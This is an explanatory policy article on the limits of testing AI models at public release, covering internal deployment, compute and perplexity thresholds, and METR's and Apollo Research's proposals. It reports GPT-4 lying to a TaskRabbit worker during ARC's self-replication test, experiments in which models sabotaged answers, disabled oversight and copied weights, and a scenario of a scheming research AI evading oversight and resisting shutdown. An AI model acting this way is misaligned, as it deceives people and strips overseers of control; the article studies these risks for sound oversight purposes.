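# Internal deployment, AI-automated research and the limits of testing AI models before release

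## How capability tests came to be tied to release

The companies that build the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, test new models for dangerous abilities. They check, for example, how much a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer systems. Since 2023 they have timed most of these tests to the model's public release. Outsiders usually first learn the results at release, from a report called a system card.

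By the time a model is tested for release, staff at the company that made it have often been using it for some time to write code and, increasingly, to do research on the next generation of models. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes this internal use as "upstream" of public use, because it affects which products exist later and how soon they arrive. A test timed to release can protect the public from the released product, but it comes too late to give warning of anything the model did, or helped its developer to build, in the weeks or months before.

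### From training to release

Training usually has two stages, as OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* explains. In pretraining, the developer trains the model to predict the next word in a vast body of text, mostly from the internet. The developer then fine-tunes the model with reinforcement learning, which rewards the kinds of output the developer wants. For GPT-4, the reward was based on human raters' preferences. When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in 2023, it wrote that the model's abilities seemed to come mainly from pretraining and that reinforcement learning did not improve its exam results. Developers have since also used reinforcement learning to build skills such as programming, so a model can keep gaining abilities after pretraining.

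As a model trains, the developer saves copies of it, called checkpoints, and can test any of them. OpenAI built automatic tests to compare GPT-4's checkpoints during training by how readily they produced hate speech, self-harm advice or illicit advice. The tests did not measure how much harm a determined user could do with a checkpoint.

Once a checkpoint is useful, some employees try it on real work, and if it does well the company opens it to many more. This is internal deployment, a developer's use of its own model for real work, whether or not the public can also use the model. Kwon and Casper limit the term to systems that only the developer can use. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) disagrees and defines it by the work the model does, such as AI research, evaluating other models or maintaining core infrastructure, because the public has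 an interest in how much autonomy a model has in such work even when anyone can buy access to it. Models that only the developer can use pose an additional problem, because outsiders have difficulty finding out what these models can do. An internal model, in this narrower sense, is one that its developer uses but has not released.

*Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) notes that some internal models are later released to the public, while others may never be. According to an updated version of the paper, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 all appear to have been used internally before release.

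The release lag is the time between a model's wide use inside the developer and its public release. According to *Claude Mythos Preview*, a set of online notes on the system card for Anthropic's model of that name, an early version went into internal use on 24 February 2026, and Anthropic published the card six weeks later, on 7 April. Six weeks is only a rough measure of the lag, because the first internal access may have been narrow and Anthropic was still holding the model back from general sale in April. Unusually, Anthropic also carried out an alignment assessment, a check on how the model tends to behave, before it let staff use the model at all.

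Outside testers normally start much later. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, a group that studies what AI systems can do, said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that testers often get 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. After release, the model keeps changing. When OpenAI launched GPT-4, it told programmers that its service would automatically move them to newer versions unless they chose to stay on the March version, which it would support until mid-June. Evaluators who tested the model in spring could not assume that customers were still using the same version in autumn.

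### What an evaluation measures, and what follows from it

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, especially anything dangerous, whether or not the model normally does it. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but a refusal can hide an ability without removing it. Evaluators therefore try to find the most a model can do, often by connecting it to other software. One expert who tested GPT-4 for OpenAI gave it tools to search for chemistry papers and molecules, check suppliers' catalogues and plan chemical syntheses. Starting from a leukaemia drug, the model used these tools to find similar compounds on sale. OpenAI noted that a user could do the same starting from a dangerous compound.

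The nonprofit Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR) needs at least one to two weeks to measure a model's capabilities, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it publishes its measurements. Staff first get the model running and use a small set of practice tasks to choose the surrounding software. They then launch six attempts at each task in a larger set, about a thousand attempts in all, and reviewers look through those that software or staff have flagged for cheating.

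METR reports the result as a time horizon, a measure introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's time horizon is the time a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. A two-hour horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the model can work unattended, since AI agents typically finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do.

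A developer has to act on a test score only when its own policy, or a law, sets a capability threshold, a level of ability that calls for stronger safeguards. Developers publish their thresholds in frontier safety policies, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, where they also explain which capabilities they test for and how they respond to the results. If a policy has a threshold for help with biological weapons, for example, the developer runs biology tests shortly before launch and judges whether the results cross it. If they do, the developer has to train the model to refuse more requests, filter its outputs, protect its files more closely or postpone the launch.

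This sort of testing is release-gated, meaning that its timing and consequences depend on the model's public release. Release-gated testing can start while a model is still in development. For example, OpenAI had expert testers work on early checkpoints of GPT-4o as part of "deployment preparation".

### GPT-4, August 2022 to March 2023

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and began recruiting outside experts the same month. Over the following months, more than 50 experts worked with early versions of the model and versions with unfinished safeguards. OpenAI tested the launch version on 10 March 2023, and Fortune (2023) reported on 15 March that the model was on sale to ChatGPT Plus subscribers and businesses. OpenAI counted six of the about seven months since the end of training as safety research, risk assessment and improvement.

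One outside tester was the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit whose evaluations team later became METR. ARC built a simple program around GPT-4 that let the model run code, reason in writing and hand work to copies of itself. It then tested whether this program, given a rented server and a little money, could earn more, copy itself and make itself harder to stop, all without human help. The tasks included carrying out a phishing attack on a particular person and installing an open-source language model on a new server. In the best-known episode, the model asked a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out robots. The worker asked whether it was a robot, and the model replied that it had a vision impairment. Overall, though, ARC found the versions it tested ineffective at replicating themselves.

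OpenAI listed limits to the finding. ARC could not fine-tune the model for the task, which might have changed the result. ARC also never had the final version, which could handle longer texts and in some cases solved problems better. Weaknesses in both areas had helped hold the earlier versions back. OpenAI wrote that a reliable judgement of the launch version would need further experiments, on the final version and with fine-tuning by ARC, but it launched the model before anyone had done them.

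OpenAI was meanwhile already using GPT-4 internally. In its launch announcement, the company reported using the model for support, sales, content moderation and programming, and to help people evaluate the outputs of AI systems. It gave no starting date, so GPT-4's release lag is known only to have been shorter than the roughly seven months between the end of training and the launch. ARC's question applied during those months as much as afterwards, because a model able to copy itself to another server could have tried to do so from inside OpenAI.

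In 2023, waiting a long time before releasing a model was considered cautious. OpenAI worried that launching GPT-4 would speed up a race between AI companies, and expert forecasters it consulted predicted that delaying the launch by another six months would reduce this effect. But the forecast was about how competitors would react, and such a delay also gives the developer six more months with a model that the public does not have.

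### Why release became the gate

Testing before release is the usual way to make products safe. METR's January 2025 essay *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* compares it to crash tests for cars, choking tests for toys and clinical trials for medical devices. The main danger from these products is to consumers, who do not encounter them until they are sold. The same reasoning applies to AI when the harm comes from malicious customers or mass adoption, and METR accepts that tests before release can prevent many such harms. But it does not cover the harm a model can do before anyone outside the developer has access, for instance if the model is stolen or the developer's own staff misuse it, so METR argued for earlier tests.

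Early public commitments used the language of product safety. In the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), seven companies agreed to internal and external security testing of their systems before release, under a heading about making products safe before the public gets them. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2023), a Washington think tank, reported that an accompanying document limited the promises to models more powerful overall than the best then in existence. The companies also promised to protect unreleased models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, but did not promise to test a model before using it themselves.

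In May 2024, sixteen companies signed a broader set of promises, the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They agreed to define thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, to publish safety frameworks and, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy a model at all. They also agreed to assess risks before deployment and, "as appropriate, before and during training". As written, the promises reached well beyond release, but "as appropriate" left the earlier tests to each company's judgement. The document also did not define deployment, so a company could take it to mean release to customers. Governments were also trying a different trigger for testing in these years, the amount of computing power a developer uses to train a model.

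Outsiders could test only what companies gave them access to. At the Bletchley summit on AI safety in November 2023, four leading developers agreed to let their systems be tested before deployment. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024), which cited reporting by Politico, three of the four had not given the UK's AI Safety Institute pre-deployment access by late April 2024.

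When companies do grant access, it can be very short. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' abilities in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days with the Astra model before its release in 2026. It got four, and reduced the scope of its assessment. An independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more, according to a voluntary standard that several evaluation groups have adopted. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" in these arrangements. NPR found no law requiring them to give outside evaluators access.

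Bargaining power only partly explains late testing, which also has a technical argument in its favour. ARC got access to GPT-4 early, so it tested a different version from the one OpenAI released. An evaluator who starts in the last two weeks before release is more likely to see the finished model, but has too little time to examine it properly.

### Whether, when and by whom

A company that says it has tested a model may have tested one version and used or sold another, as happened with ARC's testing of GPT-4. Strictly speaking, the version used or sold did not go through that test.

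What a test result can still change depends on when it arrives. The earliest warning would come before training is complete. OpenAI made a start on this with GPT-4, predicting the model's final training error from models that used a ten-thousandth of the computing power or less, and its score on part of a programming test from models that used a thousandth. It added that some abilities remained hard to predict. If a bad result arrives before internal use, a company could keep the model off its own systems. If it arrives just before release, the company can only withhold the model from the public. Public measurements come later still. METR publishes a time horizon only once a model is public, and it added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart on 8 May 2026, more than ten weeks after the first internal use. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), however, METR examined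 companies and their internal models in a process that it designed to repeat periodically, regardless of release dates.

Who runs the test also matters. A developer's staff can examine a model at any time, but their employer has a financial stake in the result. Outside evaluators bring independence and specialist knowledge, but they face pressure too. METR has disclosed that its work with nonpublic models and its free use of companies' products give it an incentive to stay on good terms with those companies.

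Release may become a less dependable occasion for testing. In the interviews behind *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), 20 participants gave a clear view on what AI companies would do with models capable of AI research. Half expected the companies to keep such models internal, and only a fifth expected a public release. These are guesses from a small group, and the interviewees also saw commercial pressure to release. But tests run only at release would miss any model that stays internal, and would reach many others only after months of internal use.

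## 2023 to 2024: computing power as the trigger for testing

In 2023 and 2024, governments in the United States and Europe tied new testing and reporting rules to training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Because such rules do not depend on release, they can require a report or a test during training or even before it begins. But they give useful warning only as long as compute is a good guide to what a model can do, and compute has become a less reliable guide since 2023.

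### Why regulators chose compute

Compute is easy to count. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of the Nvidia A100, an AI training chip that can perform about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week at its full rated speed. At that rate, ten thousand of these chips would need about a year to reach 10²⁶ operations. Because large runs are expensive, developers plan them carefully and can estimate the total compute before they start. The cloud companies that rent out the chips can confirm the figure without seeing the model's design or training data. Capability tests cannot give such early notice because they require an existing model.

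Compute also tracked capability. Researchers had found scaling laws, which showed that a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, falls predictably as training compute increases. Models with lower loss tended to do better on practical tasks. From 2010 on, developers had roughly quadrupled the compute used in their training runs every year. Heim and Koessler write that compute correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk. Because none of these correlations is perfect, they call compute only a "very crude proxy for risk".

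Computing thresholds were also attractive because of what it cost to reach them. At 2024 prices, renting the chips would have cost about $70 million for a run of 10²⁶ operations and about $7 million for one of 10²⁵. These figures are optimistic and leave out staff and earlier experiments. Even at those prices, a rule set at either level would have exempted most startups and universities.

### The fixed triggers

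President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of 30 October 2023, set a reporting trigger of 10²⁶ operations used in training. Companies developing a model above that trigger, or showing an intent to develop one, had to report to the federal government "on an ongoing basis" (Federal Register, 2023). The reports had to cover current and planned training, the protection of the model's weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to draw dangerous behaviour out of a model. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the trigger was 10²³ operations. Owners also had to report computing clusters that could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations per second, enough to complete 10²⁶ operations in under 12 days.

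The order required companies to share the results of red-team tests, but not to run them. Heim and Koessler thought this would push companies to test anyway, because a company with nothing to share would look irresponsible. The reports on planned training were more unusual because the government could have learned about a model before it existed. The order had little time to work. By July 2024 no company had officially reported a model above 10²⁶ operations, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A second order that month (Federal Register, 2025) required officials to review everything their agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind anything that stood in the way of American dominance in AI. It set no compute trigger. State legislators later reused the earlier threshold in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which both apply to developers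 of models above 10²⁶ operations.

The European Union chose a figure ten times lower. Under Article 51 of its AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model crossing this threshold, or of learning that it will, and must then evaluate the model and manage its risks. The developer can try to show that a particular model does not pose such a risk despite exceeding the threshold. The Commission can also designate models on other grounds, such as the number of users. By mid-2024, several models on sale were already above the European threshold, including GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra by outside estimates, but no reported model had reached the American one.

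People disagreed about which compute to count. A recital in the AI Act's explanatory preamble includes the compute used for pretraining, fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data. Heim and Koessler wanted to count only pretraining. They pointed out that fine-tuning usually took only about 1% as much compute, and that a developer would otherwise have to recalculate the total, and perhaps repeat its tests, for every fine-tuned version. The choice made little difference to the total in 2024, but it began to matter once developers found ways to gain a great deal of capability after pretraining.

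### Effective compute

A company can also set a testing trigger that changes as its own models change. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) defined "scaling" as any broad increase in a model's capabilities, whether from more compute or better algorithms, and committed the company to looking for warning signs during training.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) required comprehensive testing of a model if it was "notably more capable" than the last model to go through such testing. This meant either a rise of four times or more in effective compute, or six months' worth of fine-tuning and other methods of drawing out a model's capabilities. Otherwise, the model needed no further testing, although the company's Responsible Scaling Officer could still order it. Google DeepMind's 2024 framework used a sixfold rise in effective compute.

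Effective compute combines the size of a training run with the quality of the methods:

E = C × A

Here C is training compute. A is the algorithmic gain, the factor by which better methods have reduced the compute needed for a given performance since a reference date. If a developer can now match a model from that date with a third of the compute, A has risen from 1 to 3.

Suppose algorithmic efficiency, A, triples every year. A model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would take 10²⁶ ÷ 3³, or about 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, in three years. If A grew sixfold a year, it would take only about 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP. In both cases, the future model would be well below the European and American triggers despite being as capable as today's model. A fixed trigger therefore misses increasingly capable models as methods improve.

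In the second example, a developer increases its compute fivefold each year and makes a threefold algorithmic gain, so its effective compute grows 15-fold a year. A fourfold rise, which triggers a full round of tests, takes ln 4 ÷ ln 15 of a year, or about 6.1 months. If automated research raises the yearly algorithmic gain to ninefold, effective compute grows 45-fold a year and tests are required about every 4.4 months. Unlike a fixed trigger, a relative trigger therefore requires more frequent testing when research speeds up.

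It does so only if the developer notices that A has changed. If A is growing ninefold a year but the developer still assumes threefold, it will wait 6.1 months for its next round of tests, and by then effective compute will have risen about sevenfold. Outsiders would have difficulty catching the error. They can estimate C from chips, electricity and spending, but A depends on unpublished methods and on comparisons between internal models, which only the developer can make. Heim and Koessler therefore thought effective compute suitable for companies' own policies but advised regulators against using it.

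Even inside a company, A is hard to measure in full. Anthropic had no metric for the effect of fine-tuning and similar improvements, so it added the six-month condition to count them in calendar time. It has since rebuilt the policy. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since 8 July, is organised around a safety roadmap and a series of Risk Reports, which have their own timing rules.

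### How fast algorithms improve

Estimates of A differ enough to change what either kind of trigger would do. In 2024, Anson Ho and colleagues put the gain at about threefold a year. In December 2025, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, estimated about sixfold, with a range from 1 (no gain) to 50. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, estimated 16-fold to 60-fold a year for what it calls catch-up progress, the fall in the compute needed to match an earlier model's capability.

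Heim and Koessler note that researchers have not agreed on which measure of performance to hold constant, or at what stage of a model's development to measure it. Loss changes smoothly and is easy to measure, but it is a poor guide to practical effects. Benchmarks are closer to practical use, but scores on them can jump suddenly. If researchers measure a model after fine-tuning, they also count improvements that require very little compute. Studies that Heim and Koessler cite found that such improvements could raise performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would.

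Catch-up progress differs from a leader's progress towards a new capability, because a follower knows that the goal is reachable and can often copy published methods or train on the outputs of existing models. A fixed trigger is supposed to catch any developer with a model of a certain strength, including followers, so MIRI's figure is the relevant one. At a rate of 16 to 60 times a year, a follower could match a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP using less than 10²⁵ FLOP after about seven to ten months.

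For a leading company's relative trigger, the rate at the frontier matters more, and it is very uncertain. If compute grows fivefold a year, a fourfold trigger would fire about every five months under Epoch's central estimate, about every ten months at the bottom of its range, and about every three at the top. A company could defend any figure in that range, and the amount of testing required would vary greatly depending on which it chose.

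### Capability from reinforcement learning and inference

From 2024 on, developers found large gains outside pretraining by using reinforcement learning to train models to reason step by step, which at first took a small share of the total compute. The forum post *METR Time Horizons*, written after METR updated its measurements in early 2026, puts the doubling time of AI models' time horizons at about 3.5 months since 2024, against 7 months on the earlier trend. After two years at the faster pace, time horizons would be about ten times as long as the old trend predicted. The post argues that companies achieved the faster pace without increasing their compute any faster than before. METR later found that faster growth in compute did not cause the acceleration at Anthropic either.

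The post relies mostly on METR's tasks, which test programming, a skill AI companies focus on. As a check, it notes that progress on the broader Epoch Capabilities Index also roughly doubled in speed in early 2024. The post predicts that the pace will fall back in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning uses a sizeable share of compute and companies can no longer multiply it cheaply. If so, training compute would become a better guide again, as long as regulators include reinforcement learning in the total, as the EU recital does. The pretraining-only count that Heim and Koessler preferred would still leave reinforcement learning out.

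Some newer models are more capable than earlier ones but were trained with less compute. Epoch estimated that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5, released in August 2025, than for GPT-4.5, released earlier that year. A testing trigger based on increases in raw training compute would not have required new tests of GPT-5.

Training compute also leaves out inference compute, the operations a model performs when someone uses it. Reasoning models write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, and up to a point they do better when they can write more. The philosopher Toby Ord argued in 2025 that greater use of inference compute had become an important source of progress. *METR Time Horizons* adds that if it was the main source, progress should soon slow down again. The same trained model can also have quite different capabilities depending on how much its user spends on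 each task.

A developer that deploys a model internally controls its own chips, so it can run the model on a research problem for longer, or in more parallel copies, than most customers could afford. Its staff may therefore see abilities that a test on an ordinary budget would miss. A testing trigger based on training compute would not account for this difference, because running the model more does not change the training total.

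### The case for a cheap first filter

Sara Hooker, an AI researcher, argued in 2024 that training compute was a doubtful proxy for risk and that thresholds based on it might soon be obsolete. Heim and Koessler agreed that the proxy was crude, but thought it good enough for a first filter. Under their scheme, a developer whose model crosses the compute threshold only has to notify the regulator, examine the model and take a few precautions. Capability tests then determine which safeguards the model needs, and the developer can drop the precautions if they turn out to be unnecessary. They compared this with the EU's Digital Services Act, which uses a simple threshold of 45 million monthly users to identify the online platforms that must assess their risks.

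The defence holds up fairly well for the largest developers. A company that trains far above 10²⁶ FLOP will cross the threshold with each large new model, so the filter keeps catching its models even as algorithms improve. But the threshold is no guide to when to test. Once a model has crossed it, the compute total does not distinguish a harmless checkpoint from a dangerous one later in the same run, or a first version from one that months of fine-tuning have made much stronger.

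Regulators could lower the threshold every year to keep pace with better algorithms. But Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computing power a dollar buys doubles about every two years. A falling threshold would therefore bring in startups and university groups whose models may pose little risk, and the regulator would have to supervise them all. Heim and Koessler saw reasons to move the threshold in either direction and wanted regulators to review it at least every couple of months. Both Biden's order and the EU AI Act required officials to keep their thresholds up to date but set no formula for doing so.

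One alternative is to test at fixed intervals. Anthropic's six-month condition did this in part, and METR also intends its assessments of internal models to be periodic. Fixed intervals don't require an estimate of A, and an outsider can check compliance from the test dates. But a fixed interval covers more progress when research accelerates. In the earlier example, effective compute rises about 3.9 times in six months at the normal rate of progress, but 6.7 times once algorithmic gains have sped up.

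Measured capability can also serve as a trigger. Anthropic's 2024 policy set an early checkpoint for AI research automation, which was the ability to do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. When a model reached it, the company would test for the full threshold, the ability to automate the work of a junior researcher or to speed up AI progress dramatically. The company could thus use a less demanding test to decide when to run a more demanding one. Capability tests can détect gains from any source, including reinforcement learning and extra inference. But they can't begin until there is a model to test, and Heim and Koessler list other problems: evaluators can rarely prove that an ability is absent, small changes in wording can alter the results, and a company or a deceptive model could deliberately lower the score.

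A rule could also apply to any company that spends more than a stated sum on AI research. It would cover models the company never releases, as well as the experiments that raise A. Like a fixed compute trigger, it would identify which companies to watch but not when one of their models needs a test. Regulators would still need a measure of progress inside the company to determine that.

### OpenAI's measure of pretraining progress

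In November 2026 OpenAI proposed one and published its own figures. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, recommends that developers compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Models read text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. To calculate log-perplexity, researchers take a text that was not in the training data, find the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, and average the logarithms of those probabilities with the sign reversed:

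L = −(1/N) × Σ log pᵢ

where N is the number of tokens and pᵢ the probability that the model gave to token i. Lower scores are better.

OpenAI measured its models on its own internal code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Recent models have gone below 0.8, and one at about 0.76 began to solve open math problems that OpenAI's researchers had been giving its models for more than a year. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, the typical probability (the geometric mean) that the model assigned to the correct token rose from about 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% at 0.76. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at around 0.68 to 0.70, which would correspond to about 50%, but he does not know what they will be.

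Perplexity falls both when a developer trains with more compute and when the developer finds a better pretraining method, so it avoids a weakness of compute triggers. The developer does not have to separate these two effects, and can measure any checkpoint during pretraining. Pachocki considers the matter urgent because AI might soon do to pretraining research what it has done in mathematics. He thinks an "avalanche" of advances in pretraining is conceivable as early as 2027. If these advances came without an increase in the number of chips, a compute trigger would not detect them. So far, he attributes the steep improvement in OpenAI's scores in 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to automation.

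He proposes that developers agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and stay below it until they have better ways to understand and monitor their models. One possible condition for exceeding the limit is a successor to current methods of monitoring a model's written reasoning. He also wants common rules for evaluating new models and checking the arguments for their safety by the time anyone first uses them, which would be before release.

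The measure has clear gaps, and OpenAI itself lists several of them. Step-by-step reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without changing its perplexity. Some of the text is inherently unpredictable, so perplexity has a floor, and nobody knows how low it is. As models approach that floor, ever smaller improvements in perplexity will mean larger gains in ability. Companies also measure perplexity on different data.

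In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz points out that the perplexity scores OpenAI published barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. He concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. Heim and Koessler had expected in 2024 that such methods would not let a model skip several generations of scaling. A limit based on perplexity alone would have captured almost none of the change in what OpenAI's models could do. Mowshowitz also reports that Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but adds that OpenAI used only a small amount of held-out data.

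Comparisons between companies are harder still, because each company divides text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, warns that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its perplexity per token. For example, two models might predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 100. If one company divides the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 125, their models' losses per token are 1.0 and 0.8, a larger difference than the one between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Developers could correct for this by measuring loss per character, but they would still need to agree on a text that none of them had used in training.

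Staff at METR were more favourable. One, quoted by Mowshowitz, doubted that perplexity was exactly the right metric for pacing AI development but thought it much better than compute, because much of the recent acceleration seemed to come from using compute more efficiently. Mowshowitz suggests that each company start by publishing the scores of its own successive models, even if nobody can yet compare them with another company's. Outsiders could then see whether pretraining was speeding up inside a company, as long as it promptly reported scores for its unreleased models too.

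OpenAI returned to the subject on 30 November with the post *People must remain in control of the future*. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) attributes the post to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman. The post calls perplexity the company's "closest approximation of model IQ" and recommends using it with other evaluations to set common thresholds. Developers would have to show that they can still monitor their models before passing the first threshold. The post does not give a perplexity score for that threshold.

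## 2025: the case for testing before internal use

Measures such as compute and perplexity can help decide which models need testing. In early 2025, two organisations that evaluate models addressed when to test them, arguing that the usual time, just before release, was too late. METR made the case in its January essay, which listed its own past work among the tests done at that stage. In April, *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report for the evaluation group Apollo Research, proposed rules for how companies use their own most advanced systems.

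Testing models earlier already had some support. Partnership on AI (2024), a nonprofit coalition that includes technology companies, had advised developers to forecast a model's capabilities before building it, start small and test for risks along the way. It described this approach as "emerging and less-explored".

### How a model can do harm before release

METR first argues that someone who steals a model's weights can put it to dangerous use, whether or not the developer releases it. The developer also has less control over this risk than over others. It can stop customers from misusing a model by taking it offline, and employees by cutting off their access. But the weights remain worth stealing as long as the company stores them, even if nobody is using the model, so the risk begins during training, as soon as a checkpoint is good enough to steal.

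In *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems*, a report for the think tank IAPS, Acharya and Delaney argue that internal models may be well ahead of public ones in areas such as cybersecurity and biotechnology, which would make them a prime target for foreign governments. They think AI companies' security is probably not good enough to stop such attackers.

METR also worries that the company's own staff might misuse a model for ideological or practical reasons. Staff may also have access to versions that the public never gets. Stix and colleagues give the example of "helpful-only" models, which developers use in research and which comply with every request, including harmful ones. Testing the public version, which refuses such requests, would not show what an employee could do with a helpful-only model.

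Finally, the model may pursue goals that its developer did not intend. METR suggests that an AI agent working inside a company could sabotage research, copy its own weights to outside computers, or persuade or coerce people into helping it. It thinks some of this could happen even during training. In 2025 the evidence came from controlled experiments. Stix and colleagues cite tests in which models slipped subtle mistakes into their answers, tried to disable their oversight and tried to copy what they believed were their weights to another server. They call some of this behaviour "incompetent". Neither they nor METR pointed to a case from a company's everyday work, but incidents in summer 2026 made the concern less hypothetical.

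METR also objected to the secrecy. A company that announces a model only at release exposes people to these risks without their knowledge or consent, and gives them no time to prepare. METR's example is an image generator without the usual restrictions, which can produce a realistic photograph of any scene. People who know such a model exists can be more sceptical of photographs, even if they never get to use it.

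### METR's alternative

METR wanted companies to test for dangerous capabilities, at a minimum, "before widespread internal usage". It also wanted them to forecast what a model will be able to do before training it, and not to build models that their safeguards cannot handle. It said they should secure the weights of existing models before developing more powerful ones, and monitor how staff and AI agents use models internally.

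The essay also called for companies to be more open about unreleased models by publishing their rules for deciding when to scale up, disclosing dangerous capabilities and managing the risks of internal use. It recommended stronger whistleblower protection to help assure the public that companies were following these rules. METR accepted that openness can conflict with security, and that a company might sometimes have good reason to delay an announcement. More than a year later, *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* said that existing rules still did not specify what developers should reveal about internal use.

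One objection to early tests is that they may reveal little about the finished model. There was good evidence for this in 2025. ARC had tested early versions of GPT-4 that lacked some of the launch version's abilities, and later training methods could add a great deal of capability after pretraining. A reassuring result from an early checkpoint therefore does not show that the final model is safe. An alarming result is more useful, because someone could already steal or misuse that checkpoint, whatever the developer does to the model afterwards.

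The objection is also weaker against METR's minimum demand than against tests early in training. A company about to open a model to most of its staff has a specific version that evaluators can test. They would need to test again before release if the model had changed much. METR wanted to keep release tests, which it considered probably necessary but not sufficient.

The case for relying on forecasts was weaker. METR cited two studies from 2024, one on predicting capabilities from the scores of existing models and one on how performance improves when a model uses more computing power to answer. But OpenAI had warned at GPT-4's launch that some abilities remained hard to predict. So in 2025 a company could use forecasts to help decide when to test a model, but not to replace the test.

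### Apollo's two scenarios

Stix and colleagues define internal deployment as making an AI system available for access or use "exclusively for the developing organization". This narrower sense of the term excludes models that customers can also use. They expected companies to keep more of their best models to themselves. A model that can do the work of AI researchers might be worth more to its developer for research than as a product, and withholding it would also keep it from competitors.

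The evidence that companies were already doing this was thin, as the authors acknowledge. Besides the months OpenAI had GPT-4 before releasing it, they cite the company's Voice Engine system, which OpenAI had finished more than a year before the public saw it. An Anthropic employee had also said the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT came out. These cases show that companies sometimes held models back for a long time, but not how much work the models did in the meantime.

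In the report's first scenario, a company loses control of AI systems that it uses for AI research. This could happen partly because progress becomes too fast to supervise. The authors assume that the yearly algorithmic gain is normally threefold, and that AI researchers raise it to ninefold. A normal year's progress then takes t years, where

9ᵗ = 3, so t = 0.5

or six months. The authors describe this as tripling the rate of progress, but it only doubles it. Three times the speed would mean a 27-fold gain each year, and would compress a year's progress into four months. The calculation assumes the speed-up and does not show that one is likely, a question that formal models of the feedback loop address.

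The company could also lose control because the AI system is scheming, meaning that it covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend while appearing to cooperate. In the paper's scenario, a system has the broad mission of improving AI research. It does well at first, perhaps by making training three times cheaper, so the company gives it more computing power and freedom. Then it meets obstacles, such as ethics reviews and people who want to change its goal. It quietly works around one of them, its work improves, and training reinforces the behaviour. Over time it learns to routinely seek resources and evade oversight. It might hide copies of itself or sabotage safety research, and by the time anyone notices, the company may depend on it too heavily to shut it down.

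In the second scenario, a company makes very rapid progress through software alone, so it does not need to build the large data centres that would alert outsiders. A few executives and trusted researchers with exclusive access to the resulting system could gain enormous economic and political power before governments knew it existed. In the extreme case, they could use it to carry out a coup, for example by hacking automated military systems. This scenario was the most speculative part of the report because it depends on capabilities no system had in 2025.

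### Which risks a release test can catch

The table assumes that evaluators test the model in the last few weeks before release.

| Risk | When it can begin | What a test before release does |
|---|---|---|
| Customers or other members of the public misuse the model | At release | Catches it in time |
| Outsiders steal the weights | Once a checkpoint is worth stealing | Catches it late: the company can improve its security but cannot recover a stolen copy |
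| Employees misuse the model | At first internal access | Catches it late: the company can restrict access only from then on |
| The model pursues unintended goals | During training or internal use | Catches it late, or misses it if the model hides its behaviour |
| AI research runs out of control | When the model starts doing research | Catches it late: the model may already have helped to build its successor |
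| A small group secretly gains power | When the group gets exclusive access | Misses it if the group never releases the model |

The risk of public misuse is the strongest argument for the old practice of testing models before public release. At that point, the company still fully controls whether customers get the model, so it can add safeguards or cancel the launch. This worked to some extent in 2025. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) notes that recent models had crossed capability thresholds related to weapons of mass destruction, and that developers had responded with stronger protections.

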